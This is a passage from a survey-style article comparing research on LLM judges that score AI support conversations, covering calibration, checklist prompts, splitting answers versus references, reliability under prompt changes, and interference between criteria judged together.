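The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was rated 1959 and the worst, gpt-oss-20b, 762. The median pair with a missed clarification was rated 1525 and the median pair with a disorganised answer 1475. Made-up answers and needless refusals were the easiest to identify, with medians of 849. Putting these ratings into the formula gives the following chances of full credit on a typical pair:

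| Judge | Missed clarification | Disorganised answer | Made-up answer or needless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 94% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 71% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 55% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1% | 2% | 38% |

Contradictions and forgotten instructions, which a judge can only detect by comparing turns, fell between these extremes. A judge can usually find the two hardest flaws by reading one exchange carefully, so keeping track of earlier turns was not the judges' main difficulty in these conversations. This may not hold in long support conversations, because the assistant's replies here were only two to five sentences long and the judges knew that exactly one was flawed.

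The result for missed clarifications is less certain than it looks, because people also seem to find it hard to agree on when a question is ambiguous enough that the assistant should ask. Missed clarifications accounted for 11 of the 17 pairs that the human reviewers rejected and 23 of the 34 pairs in the hardest 5%. Some of the judges' remaining "mistakes" may therefore be reasonable disagreements.

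Weak judges often noticed that something was wrong but labeled it evasion. The weakest overused that label by about 42 percentage points. A module that checked only for missed clarifications would not have to choose among seven labels, so it might avoid this error. Tang and colleagues did not test such modules. They did try four new single-call prompts with Claude Opus 4.7, two of which explained how to tell commonly confused flaws apart. None raised its performance to that of the older Opus 4.6 with the original prompt, though separate calls might still have helped.

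The judges' ranking also depended on which model wrote the conversations. When Opus 4.7 wrote them, it rose from eleventh to third, and GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh. The order of the other 19 judges barely changed.

Tang and colleagues also tried pointwise judging on 100 of the pairs, with the judges scoring each conversation separately from 1 to 10. A shop needs this format for live traffic. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good conversations more than 4 points higher than the flawed ones on average. For the three weakest judges, the gap was less than 1 point, so one bad turn hardly affected the conversation's score. A shop using such a judge might miss a false refund promise in an otherwise pleasant chat.

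### Dividing the conversation or correcting the scores

*MELISSA* divides conversations hierarchically and learns from human scores how to correct the judge's scores. The correction adjusts the scores themselves, so the model needs no further training. On 100 technical interviews conducted by AI and graded by experts, correction alone reduced the error by more than 50%.

Suppose a judge gives three interviews 5, 4 and 3, while the experts give them 4, 3 and 2. The judge ranks the interviews correctly but scores each one a point too high, so subtracting 1 from every score removes the error. If the judge had given 3, 5 and 4, no such adjustment could remove the error, because the interviews would still be in the wrong order. *MELISSA* concludes from its result that language models struggle more with the scale than with telling good work from bad.

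A large drop in error does not prove that the judge can tell the interviews apart. If the experts gave nearly every interview a 3, a correction that moved all the judge's scores close to 3 would also reduce the error. A better test is whether the judge ranks the interviews as the experts do.

The result shows why developers should test division and calibration separately. They can also calibrate a judge that gives one score to a whole interview. If they replace an uncalibrated judge with one that is both divided and calibrated, and the error falls by half, calibration may account for the whole improvement. Similarly, *MELISSA* found that a calibrated GPT-4o-mini beat an uncalibrated Claude 3.5. That is a good reason for developers who have human scores to try calibration before paying for a larger model, but it doesn't show which model is better when both are calibrated.

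*MELISSA* has optional audit modules that review the evaluation and can edit it, but adding them did not reliably help. When the original scores were already well calibrated, the audits often made them worse with unnecessary edits, though the audits may give some indication of how confident the system should be.

### People and judges on voice conversations

Correction works best when the judge is wrong in a consistent way. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) suggests that this consistency varies greatly between criteria. The study compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human annotators on 242 retail and telecom conversations. Three annotators used the same rubric as the judges and typically spent 24 to 36 minutes on a conversation. The table shows average scores on seven of the dimensions. The human scores come from the one annotator the study used as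 its baseline.

| Dimension | Telecom: human | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Retail: human | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn efficiency | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Needed confirmations requested | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Critical details captured | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Irreversible actions confirmed first | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
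| Safety recall | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Goal reached after a speech-recognition error | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Turns needed to recover from an error | 1.67 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 2.51 | 1.88 | 2.02 |

The judges came close to the human on turn efficiency and on whether the agent requested the confirmations it needed. The largest gaps were in safety. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava define a high score for irreversible actions as meaning that the agent obtained the customer's explicit confirmation before an action such as cancelling a plan. The human found that telecom agents nearly always did so, while the judges found that they usually did not. These definitions imply that the judges were stricter and raised false alarms, although the researchers interpret the gaps as people being stricter and the judges missing safety events.

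One cause may be the rubric. When a customer's SIM card is locked, transferring the call to a person is safe and correct, but the judges sometimes treated the transfer as a failure to finish the task. The rubric also gives nearly the same definition for "safety recall" (how consistently the agent asks for confirmation when it must) and "needed confirmations requested", yet GPT-5 gave the telecom agents 0.20 on the first and 1.00 on the second. The human data have problems too, since some averages for these two dimensions are above 1, which is impossible for a proportion.

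Error recovery depends more than any other dimension on following a conversation across turns. To count the turns recovery takes, a judge must find the error, follow the repair and recognise when the problem is solved. In telecom, both judges averaged less than one turn, even though recovery takes at least one. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava suggest that a judge reading the conversation in one pass loses track of where the error began and counts only the turn with the fix. People also found this difficult. In one telecom setting, the three annotators averaged 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0 turns, so it would be premature to treat any one of these as correct.

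The study proposes a linear correction for each dimension and describes it as more promising in retail than in telecom. Across ten dimensions, the correlation between GPT-4.1's average scores and the human's was 0.91 in retail and 0.30 in telecom. But much of the retail correlation comes from recovery turns, the only dimension with averages well above 1. Without that dimension, the correlation calculated from the published averages falls to about 0.70.

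These correlations also compare averages, not verdicts on the same conversations, so a judge could match the human average exactly while failing the wrong conversations. Similarly, multiplying the judges' telecom score for irreversible actions by five would bring it close to the human score, but would not identify the few calls in which the agent acted without permission.

### What a transcript leaves out

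The annotators and the judges both read logs of the calls, which do not show long silences, two people talking at once, or a customer trying to interrupt an agent that keeps speaking. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava note that such problems can make customers repeat themselves or hang up. Speech-recognition errors may show up only indirectly. In the telecom logs, the system often misheard phone numbers even when customers gave them in the requested format, and some customers could not get a name recognised even by spelling it out. Without the recording or the correct number, a judge may be unable to tell whether the customer misspoke or the system misheard.

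A transcript doesn't contain the customer's own opinion of the conversation, so *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) compares judges' assessments with participants' own reports of how well a conversation went. It also cites AudioJudge, a system that evaluates speech audio. AudioJudge's assessments correlated strongly with human preferences when it judged the words, the sound quality and the manner of speaking separately and then combined the results. For a voice agent, separate modules for sound quality and manner of speaking add evidence that a text-only module can't get from a transcript, even a complete one.

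## Whether narrower questions get more accurate answers

The argument for splitting an evaluation into narrower questions starts from the premise that judges answer them more accurately than broad ones. In *Prosa*, a benchmark of real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, Malaquias (2026) argues that giving a single score for many qualities requires a strong judge, while a verdict on one criterion is "simpler to elicit". A verdict that is easier to elicit can still be wrong, so testing the premise requires checking whether narrow questions bring a judge's answers closer to human reference labels.

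### Checklists instead of ratings

In *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), the judge answers a checklist of yes/no questions instead of giving a rating from 1 to 5. People first break each quality into parts. Fluency, for example, is split into formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. They write a few starting questions, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" GPT-4o then adds variations and removes questions that overlap or are irrelevant. The score is the share of questions the judge answers yes to, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

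Lee, Kim and colleagues tested 12 judge models on summaries and on chatbot replies from the Topical-Chat dataset. Their main baseline was G-Eval, a widely used prompt that asks for a numerical rating of each quality. The table shows the rank correlation with human ratings for five of the judges, and the average for all 12, calculated from the published figures.

| Judge | Replies: rating | Replies: checklist | Summaries: rating | Summaries: checklist |
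|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Mistral Small | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Mistral Large | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Average of 12 judges | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The checklist helped most where the ratings had been poor. Judges that already rated well, such as Mistral Large, barely improved, and two of the 12 judges got worse on chatbot replies. Some of the gain may come from the checklist's finer scale. The summary checklists had about 25 questions per quality, so their scores could separate summaries that would get the same score on a five-point scale.

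Checklists also made the judges agree more with one another. Kappa rose from 0.34 to 0.45 on replies and from 0.19 to 0.48 on summaries. That could make the kettle shop's pass rate depend less on which judge it uses, but judges can agree on a wrong answer.

People can disagree on the answers even when the questions look clear-cut. When three annotators answered the relevance questions for 100 summaries, their kappa was only 0.53. On a smaller sample of 20 summaries, the annotators' checklist scores correlated at 0.69 with the ratings other people had given the same summaries, so even careful human answers to the checklist don't fully reproduce an overall human rating. Lee, Kim and colleagues also expect yes/no answers to work less well on long texts, where the first half may be clear and the second half confused.

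The judge in *CheckEval* received many questions in each prompt. Lee, Kim and colleagues chose this because it was cheaper and their pilot had found no noticeable difference from asking one question at a time. *CheckEval* is therefore evidence for asking narrower questions, but not for asking each one in a separate call.

Yes/no questions can also introduce bias. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that a model that answers yes to "do you approve?" should answer no to "do you oppose?", but models often don't. *CheckEval* keeps only questions for which yes means better quality, so a judge that leans towards yes would raise every score. This may not matter when a developer ranks agents, since all of them benefit, but a module that decides whether a reply passes would miss defects. To check for inconsistent answers, the kettle shop could ask on a sample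 of conversations whether the agent followed the returns policy and, separately, whether it broke the policy. Conflicting answers would reveal a problem, but Huang notes that such a test can't distinguish a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for the first option or for a favourable verdict.

### Other evidence for narrow questions

In BinEval, the method introduced in *Ask, Don't Judge* (Cho, Chawla and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the yes/no questions from the task prompt. The model answers the questions "independently", which could mean one call for each question or separate verdicts from a single call. BinEval matched or beat G-Eval and UniEval, an earlier trained evaluator, on the two *CheckEval* datasets and on QAGS, which tests whether summaries are factually consistent with their sources. Cho and colleagues report the strongest results on factual consistency,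 which is probably the easiest of these qualities to turn into yes/no questions.

The largest reported gain comes from law. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) splits the evaluation of long answers into precision (whether the content is accurate and relevant) and recall (whether the answer includes everything it should). Its evaluator, DeCE, takes its criteria for each question from an expert's reference answer. DeCE's scores correlated at 0.78 with those of four legal experts, compared with 0.35 for a judge that gave one overall score. These figures appear in *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on Thomson Reuters' own language model by a team that includes DeCE's developers.

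DeCE scores precision and recall in independent workflows on the same judge model, so it uses separate calls, and a stronger model can't explain the gain. But DeCE also turns the reference answer into a list of requirements. That list might help a single-score judge just as much, so it is unclear how much of the difference between 0.35 and 0.78 comes from scoring precision and recall separately.

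*SCAN* (2025) separates these effects better. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, a plain pointwise prompt was 56.9% accurate, and splitting the judgement into several metrics raised this to 61.3%. Choosing the metrics by first comparing answers from different models raised accuracy to 64.7%, and also giving the judge baseline answers raised it to 69.6%. Splitting alone therefore accounts for about a third of the total gain, and the rest came from better criteria and the baseline answers.

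### Hundreds of separate questions

Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef (2026) at Apple took separate calls much further with their framework, *SESSE*, and found no overall gain in accuracy. They ran a judge on 1,985 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a dataset that labels one response in each pair as better, and had it write questions based on its mistakes. Each question states a condition and a property. If the condition applies, the judge chooses the response that better satisfies the property, and otherwise it answers "not applicable".

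The questions fall into 25 groups. For each new pair of responses, the judge first picks the relevant groups and then answers up to ten questions from each. The response with more votes wins. With ten questions per group, judging one pair takes about 282 calls, while the baseline judge reasons about both responses and picks one in a single call.

| Judge | One overall choice | Vote on narrow questions | Tied votes |
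|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5% | 93.3% | 3.5% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0% | 82.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8% | 66.3% | 21.3% |

These figures come from 1,000 new pairs and use the number of questions per group that worked best for each judge on the earlier pairs. The difference is statistically significant for the two weaker judges but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both accuracy columns leave out pairs on which the vote tied. This favors the narrow questions, because the baseline chose correctly on about two thirds of those pairs.

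The weakest judges lost the most here, although they had gained the most in *CheckEval*. Poor questions don't seem to be the reason, since Qwen2-VL-7B's best accuracy was still 66.3% when it answered questions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of its own. A small model can apparently fail on narrow questions even when a better model writes them.

The effect of narrower questions varies widely by type of request, which the averages don't show. On one set of pairs about dangerous requests, explicit questions about refusal raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 75.9% to 91.5%. On another set, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, accuracy fell by 27% in relative terms because the judge selected safety questions that didn't apply. Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef also found lower accuracy on code and reasoning, where questions about separate properties can't establish that a program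 runs or that a derivation is correct.

They recommend the method when developers need to see which criteria led to a preference. It would also cost less than the maximum, since Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with two questions per group.

### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

The studies so far usually made other changes along with narrowing the questions, such as a new scale, new criteria or more calls. Zhang changed much less. The four prompts introduced earlier, which split the answer, the reference, both or neither, have the same inputs and similarly detailed instructions. The prompt that splits neither uses a rubric covering correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and bias towards style.

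The judge labels each answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported by the reference. An answer that is correct but leaves out part of the reference counts as partially supported. Zhang built 400 test cases from each of three question-answering datasets, with two answers to each of 200 questions. One answer was always an exact copy of the reference. The other depended on the dataset:

- In TruthfulQA, it was usually a common misconception.
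- In ASQA, where a question can have several readings, it covered only half of them.
- In QAMPARI, where the answer is a list, it contained only half of the items.

The table shows each judge's accuracy in percent. Zhang ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with only two of the prompts.

| Dataset | Judge | Split the answer | Rubric | Split the reference | Split both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 90.0 |
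| | GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 80.3 |
| | Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 | 75.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 81.0 | – | – |
| QAMPARI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.3 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 92.8 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| | Gemini Flash Lite | 95.3 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3 | 99.5 | – | – |
| TruthfulQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
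| | Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3 | 93.0 | 95.5 | 96.8 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5 | 94.5 | – | – |

On ASQA, splitting the answer was 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points less accurate than the rubric and used more tokens. Splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than the rubric and used 28–29% more tokens. On QAMPARI, the rubric was already almost perfect, so splitting the reference used 63–69% more tokens for practically no gain in accuracy.

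Splitting an answer into claims doesn't show a judge what the answer left out, so the judge also needs the claims in the reference. For example, one ASQA question is about when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. According to the reference, construction of the bridge started on 28 July 1923, but work on the arch did not begin until 26 October 1928. The answer under test gives only the 1923 date. If the judge splits the answer, it gets one claim, finds it in the reference and marks the answer as supported. If it splits the reference, it gets two claims and finds that the answer lacks the date for the arch.

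This difference was largest for the weaker judges. GPT-4.1 marked 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers as incomplete when it split the answer, 46.5% when it used the rubric and 87% when it split the reference.

The kettle shop could run into the same problem. Suppose the agent tells the customer that the refund period is over and says nothing about the warranty. The claim is true, so a module that checks the agent's claims against the policy would pass the reply. A module that starts from the policy and checks the reply against it would flag the missing offer of a free replacement.

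Splitting the answer works better when the answer contradicts the reference. For a TruthfulQA question about which side of the road you have to drive on, the reference answer is that it depends on the country. Opus 4.6 rated "the right side" as partially supported with the rubric, but correctly rated it as unsupported when it split the answer. Splitting the answer was at least as accurate as the rubric for all four judges on TruthfulQA, although the difference was statistically significant only for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6. A module that looks for false promises could reasonably split the agent's reply into claims, while one that looks for missing information needs a list of what the reply should contain.

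The rubric mentioned completeness and the main answer-splitting prompt did not, which might explain the difference in their scores. Zhang therefore tried a version of the answer-splitting prompt that asked for "factual accuracy and completeness". On 50 ASQA cases, Opus 4.6 still scored 78% with this prompt, while three versions of the rubric scored 88% to 94%.

The form the judge fills in also seems to matter. The rubric prompt has a field for unsupported or missing points, but the answer-splitting prompt only has fields for claims the answer makes. When Zhang gave the rubric judge the answer-splitting form, Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 80% and GPT-4.1 from 72% to 62%, close to the 78% and 58% they scored when splitting the answer. These differences are only a few cases each, but they fit the explanation that a judge overlooks omissions when nothing prompts it to list them.

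All the prompts also ask for the verdict before the lists, so unless the judge worked through the claims beforehand, it reached its verdict before listing them. A prompt that asked for the lists first might produce different results.

### How far Zhang's results apply

The way Zhang built the answers determines their labels. An ASQA answer counts as incomplete because it covers only half of the readings in the reference, and splitting the reference is a way to check for almost exactly that. The results therefore show that this prompt enforces strict completeness well, but they don't show that people want such a strict standard.

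Zhang checked this by labelling 60 of the cases by hand. These labels differed from the constructed ones on nine cases, all incomplete ASQA answers that Zhang considered supported. One of the nine questions asks when the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution. The answer gives the correct date, 6 December 1865, but omits the date the amendment was passed, which the question didn't ask for.

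The hand labels reversed the ranking of the three prompts that Zhang compared. The table shows how many of the 60 verdicts were correct under each set of labels.

| Judge | Labels | Split the answer | Rubric | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constructed | 53 | 55 | 59 |
| | By hand | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Constructed | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| | By hand | 54 | 53 | 51 |
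| Gemini Flash Lite | Constructed | 48 | 50 | 55 |
| | By hand | 55 | 53 | 52 |

The prompt that splits the answer agrees with the hand labels on only one or two more cases than the rubric does, and the one person who assigned those labels may have seen the judges' verdicts. This is too little evidence to show which prompt is best in general, but it does show that the ranking depends on whether an answer has to be correct or has to cover everything in the reference.

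A second test used 100 answers that Claude models had written to ASQA questions. The judges that split the reference accepted only 19% to 36% of the full answers as complete. Some of those answers probably did leave something out, so the labels are unreliable, but the result suggests that such a module might be too strict in practice. A returns policy covers many situations, and a good reply mentions only the ones that apply to the customer. A module that checked the kettle shop's replies against every clause of its policy would flag nearly all of them. STARe avoids this by giving its content judge a list of requirements for each type of request.

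Zhang also didn't test separate modules. The prompt that split both the answer and the reference did worse on ASQA than the one that split only the reference, perhaps because the two tasks interfered with each other. Two separate calls might avoid that.

### A narrow question can still be unclear

In *MM-tau-p2* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026), a benchmark of text and voice support agents, the judge counts how many of the customer's tasks the agent resolved. This is much narrower than asking for an overall score, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 gave contradictory answers when the agent transferred the customer to a person.

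Most of these cases involved a locked SIM card, which also led to inconsistent judgments in the voice study by Singh, Purwar and Srivastava. In one run, GPT-4.1 counted the task as resolved on the grounds that the agent had found the cause and transferred the customer only when necessary. In another run on a similar conversation, it counted the task as unresolved because a person still had to unlock the card.

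Under the original prompt, a task is resolved when the agent provides a satisfactory resolution and transfers the customer only if "absolutely necessary". Purwar and Choudhary replaced this with a specific rule that the agent should transfer the customer only if the SIM card is locked and a person has to unlock it. The change settled two cases, but three remained split.

The new wording probably failed because it explained when the agent may transfer a customer, and the judge already accepted that the transfer was appropriate. In one of the remaining cases, the judge reasoned that the agent had acted correctly but that the customer still had no service. The prompt didn't specify whether a correct transfer counts as resolving the task. Adding this might have helped, as might asking separately whether the transfer was justified and whether the service worked again. Dialpad's judge avoids the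 problem by having a separate outcome for justified transfers.

Using a more capable judge led to a different mistake. GPT-5 treated most transfers as successes because the agent had tried everything it could, even when the transfer was not justified. Its pass rates were up to 17 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1's. Mistakes about transfers occur mainly on hard tasks, which are more likely to end in a transfer. These mistakes could distort a comparison between two agents if one transfers customers more often.

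### Some criteria are harder to judge consistently

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) compared how consistently judges apply different criteria. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates students' ability from the difficulty of exam questions. Here, the replies replace the students, and different wordings of the judge's prompt replace the exam questions. Choi and colleagues used the original prompt and three versions with small changes: typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms.

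The model assumes that each reply $j$ has a hidden quality $\theta_j$. For criteria with more than two possible scores, the probability that prompt $p$ gives the reply a score of at least $k$ is

$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

Here, $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a reply has an even chance of scoring at least $k$, and $\alpha_p$ determines how sharply the scores separate good replies from bad ones. Choi and colleagues used a similar model for yes/no criteria. From the fitted model they calculated a reliability:

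$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance of the estimated qualities}}{\text{variance of the estimated qualities} + \text{average uncertainty of each estimate}}$$

Choi and colleagues tested seven judges on five criteria for chatbot replies from Topical-Chat. They treat a reliability of 0.7 as the minimum acceptable, which means that at least 70% of the variation in scores must reflect real differences between replies.

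| Criterion | Scale | Reliability, lowest to highest judge |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | yes/no | 0.34–0.53 |
| Groundedness (use of the background facts) | yes/no | 0.70–0.73 |
| Naturalness | 3 points | 0.57–0.87 |
| Engagingness | 3 points | 0.70–0.87 |
| Coherence | 3 points | 0.79–0.86 |

Every judge scored well below 0.7 on understandability, even though it sounds like the simplest of these criteria. The yes/no format can't be the only cause, because the judges did much better on groundedness, which uses the same format. Perhaps nearly all the replies were understandable, which would leave the judges few differences to detect. The score would then be a poor way to compare replies, even if most individual verdicts were right.

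The choice of scale does affect reliability, however. When Choi and colleagues replaced the three-point scale with a five-point scale, reliability rose to at least 0.90 for naturalness, coherence and engagingness with every judge. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further improvement. *CheckEval* gets a fine scale by adding up many yes/no answers, but a module with a single yes/no question can give only two scores. That is enough for detecting a false promise, but a narrow question with five possible answers may work better for a matter of degree, such as how natural a reply sounds.

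More detailed instructions made the judges less sensitive to small changes in wording. For GPT-4o on naturalness, the variation between prompts (the standard deviation divided by the mean) fell from 0.28 to 0.10, and then to 0.01 when the judge also reasoned step by step. Reliability improved much less, and on understandability it stayed below 0.7 for every judge with either change. If this is because the test set has too few unclear replies, a longer prompt won't fix it. A developer would do better to add more unclear replies, as eBay did with rare errors when it tested STARe.

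## How criteria judged together affect one another

Separate calls are worthwhile only if judging criteria together distorts the verdicts. Suppose the kettle shop's judge checks reply A for courtesy. The reply is equally courteous whether or not the judge also checks for false promises in the same call, so the verdict should not change. If adding the second check does change it, the change is criterion interference.

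Researchers at Peking University and Tencent give a formal definition in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*. Let $M(c, R)[r]$ be the verdict that judge $M$ returns on criterion $r$ when its prompt contains conversation $c$ and rubric $R$. The judge is free of interference if

$$M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R')[r]$$

for every pair of rubrics $R$ and $R'$ that include $r$. Per-criterion judging meets this condition automatically, because the prompt never contains a second criterion.

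### Interference, halo and real correlation

Interference differs from the halo effect, in which a general impression affects every score. A judge influenced by reply A's friendly tone might miss the false promise even in a separate call, because the tone is in the conversation, not in the rubric.

Criteria can also interfere with one another without a halo effect. In one of the researchers' examples, the open-weight model Qwen3-14B graded an answer to a fill-in-the-blank question about business ethics. In separate calls, it gave the answer 3 out of 5 for comprehension and 3 for factuality. When it judged these two criteria and readability together, comprehension rose to 4 and factuality fell to 2. A general impression would have moved both scores in the same direction. The total for the three criteria stayed at 10, so a developer who looked only at totals would have missed the change.

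Some qualities do occur together in agents' responses. For example, an agent that looks up the returns policy is more likely to give a correct answer and to explain it well. A high correlation between two scores is therefore not enough to show halo or interference.

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 score news summaries on four qualities in one output. Its scores for coherence and for consistency with the article correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human raters. Since the human correlation is so much lower, a real relationship between the two qualities is unlikely to explain most of GPT-4's correlation, but the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have distinguished them in separate calls.

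Human ratings can contain halo too. Crowd workers and experts rated the same summaries for SummEval, the dataset that Stureborg and colleagues used. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that the crowd workers scored the four qualities almost interchangeably, while the experts distinguished between them. If the kettle shop's staff rate courtesy and accuracy in one sitting, their reference labels may have the same problem, and a judge with a similar halo would look more accurate than it is.

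Haldar and colleagues also examined the internal states of two judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, which judged one quality per prompt. For each quality, they looked for internal features that were active mainly on good summaries or mainly on bad ones. When they repeated the search for the same quality on different summaries, the two sets of features overlapped by 86% for Gemma and 83% for Qwen. For two different qualities, the overlap was 62% for Gemma and 40% for Qwen. The judges evidently did not apply one general notion of quality to every question, but the features they shared across qualities could still produce some halo effect even in separate calls.

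### Four tests for interference

The researchers at Peking University and Tencent test for interference by changing the rubric while the conversation stays the same:

- **Expansion** compares the verdict on a criterion by itself with the verdict when the prompt contains the whole rubric.
- **Subsetting** compares a smaller set of criteria with a larger set that includes it.
- **Reordering** puts the same criteria in a different order.
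- **Noise** adds criteria from unrelated conversations.

The tests used three datasets. HealthBench has medical conversations, each with its own list of yes/no criteria. ResearchQA has answers to scientific questions, with each criterion scored from 0 to 4. FLASK has answers to general requests, with three skills scored from 1 to 5. The table shows three of the tests for Qwen3-32B. In each cell, the first figure is the share of individual verdicts that stayed the same, and the second is the share of samples in which every verdict stayed the same.

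| Test | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 88.7% / 36% | 72.0% / 25% | 70.1% / 41% |
| Reordering | 90.0% / 42% | 74.0% / 22% | 70.3% / 45% |
| Noise | 89.2% / 42% | 72.6% / 20% | 69.4% / 43% |

Random variation explains little of this, because at least 98% of verdicts matched when the researchers repeated a prompt unchanged. But reordering the criteria changed almost as many verdicts as expansion did, even though it leaves every criterion in place. (Reordering falls outside the definition above, which treats a rubric as an unordered set.) Some of the changes may therefore come from a general sensitivity to the prompt, like the sensitivity to typing errors and line breaks that Choi and colleagues measured, rather than from the content of the other criteria.

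### Why most conversations contain a changed verdict

The gap between 88.7% and 36% follows from multiplication. If each verdict matches with probability $a$, independently of the others, then all $n$ verdicts match with probability $a^n$. For $a = 0.887$, this gives 38% with eight criteria and 34% with nine. Each conversation had at most ten criteria, so 36% is about what one would expect.

They also reported results for random subsets of two, four and eight criteria, which allow a more direct check:

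| Criteria judged together | Single verdicts that matched | All matched: predicted | All matched: measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.5% | 80.1% | 79.6% |
| 4 | 88.2% | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| 8 | 88.4% | 37.3% | 35.0% |

The close fit suggests that changed verdicts are scattered across the conversations rather than concentrated in a few difficult ones. The changes were more concentrated in ResearchQA. With eight criteria, 76% of individual verdicts matched, which predicts a full match in 11% of samples, but the measured figure was 22%.

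The table also shows that the rate of change on HealthBench hardly depended on the number of criteria. The gap described earlier, which widened as criteria were added, came from ResearchQA. With yes/no criteria and a judge like Qwen3-32B, the kettle shop would gain little by judging criteria in pairs instead of all at once. If it had six criteria and the same rate of change, about half of its conversations would have at least one verdict that depended on the judging mode. How often this altered the overall result would depend on the aggregation rule.

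These figures come from a small sample. The HealthBench test set has only 50 conversations, so 36% means 18 of them.

### How earlier verdicts affect later ones

In a whole-rubric call, the judge writes its verdicts one after another, and each verdict becomes part of the input for the next. Stureborg and colleagues found signs that this affects scores when they moved coherence to different places in the list. GPT-3.5 Turbo's correlation with expert ratings declined slightly and unevenly, from 0.400 when it scored coherence first to 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368 when it scored it second, third and fourth.

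An experiment on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number or label one has already seen, gives stronger evidence that seeing an earlier verdict affects a judge's scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) had eight judges score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, a random number below 4. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores on average in that condition, by up to 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The number alone may not explain the effect, because the conditions also differed in whether the prompt described the text as a revision.

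Labels had a similar effect. GPT-4.1 sorted human-labelled messages from a marketing system into three compliance categories. Of 167 messages that it classified correctly without an earlier label, it switched 17 (10%) to the wrong label when the prompt showed that label as a previous verdict. A warning to ignore such information reduced this to 7 of 163. But a similar warning did not reduce the shift in numerical scores on the one text where Kapetanovic and colleagues tried it. On that text, telling GPT-4.1 to evaluate each criterion separately and step by step increased the shift from 0.43 to 0.63 points. Instructions to score each dimension independently, like the one in Dialpad's prompt, may therefore offer little protection.

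An earlier verdict on the same question probably influences a judge more than a verdict on a different criterion, so these results are only indirect evidence about whole-rubric judging. They apply more directly to pipelines in which one module receives another's verdict. A shop that needs to pass information between modules could pass the evidence, such as the relevant clause of the returns policy, without the verdict.

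### SARA: training a judge on its own separate verdicts

The researchers' remedy, Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), trains a whole-rubric judge to assess each criterion as it would in a separate call. Each training step works as follows:

1. The judge assesses a conversation against the whole rubric and writes an analysis and a verdict for each criterion.
2. A program cuts this output into one analysis per criterion.
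3. A teacher model processes each analysis with only the matching criterion in its prompt, and calculates how probable each next word would be. The teacher is a copy of the judge that changes more slowly during training.
4. Training moves the judge's word probabilities towards the teacher's.

The quantity that training minimises has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{distill}} + 0.4\,L_{\text{preserve}}$$

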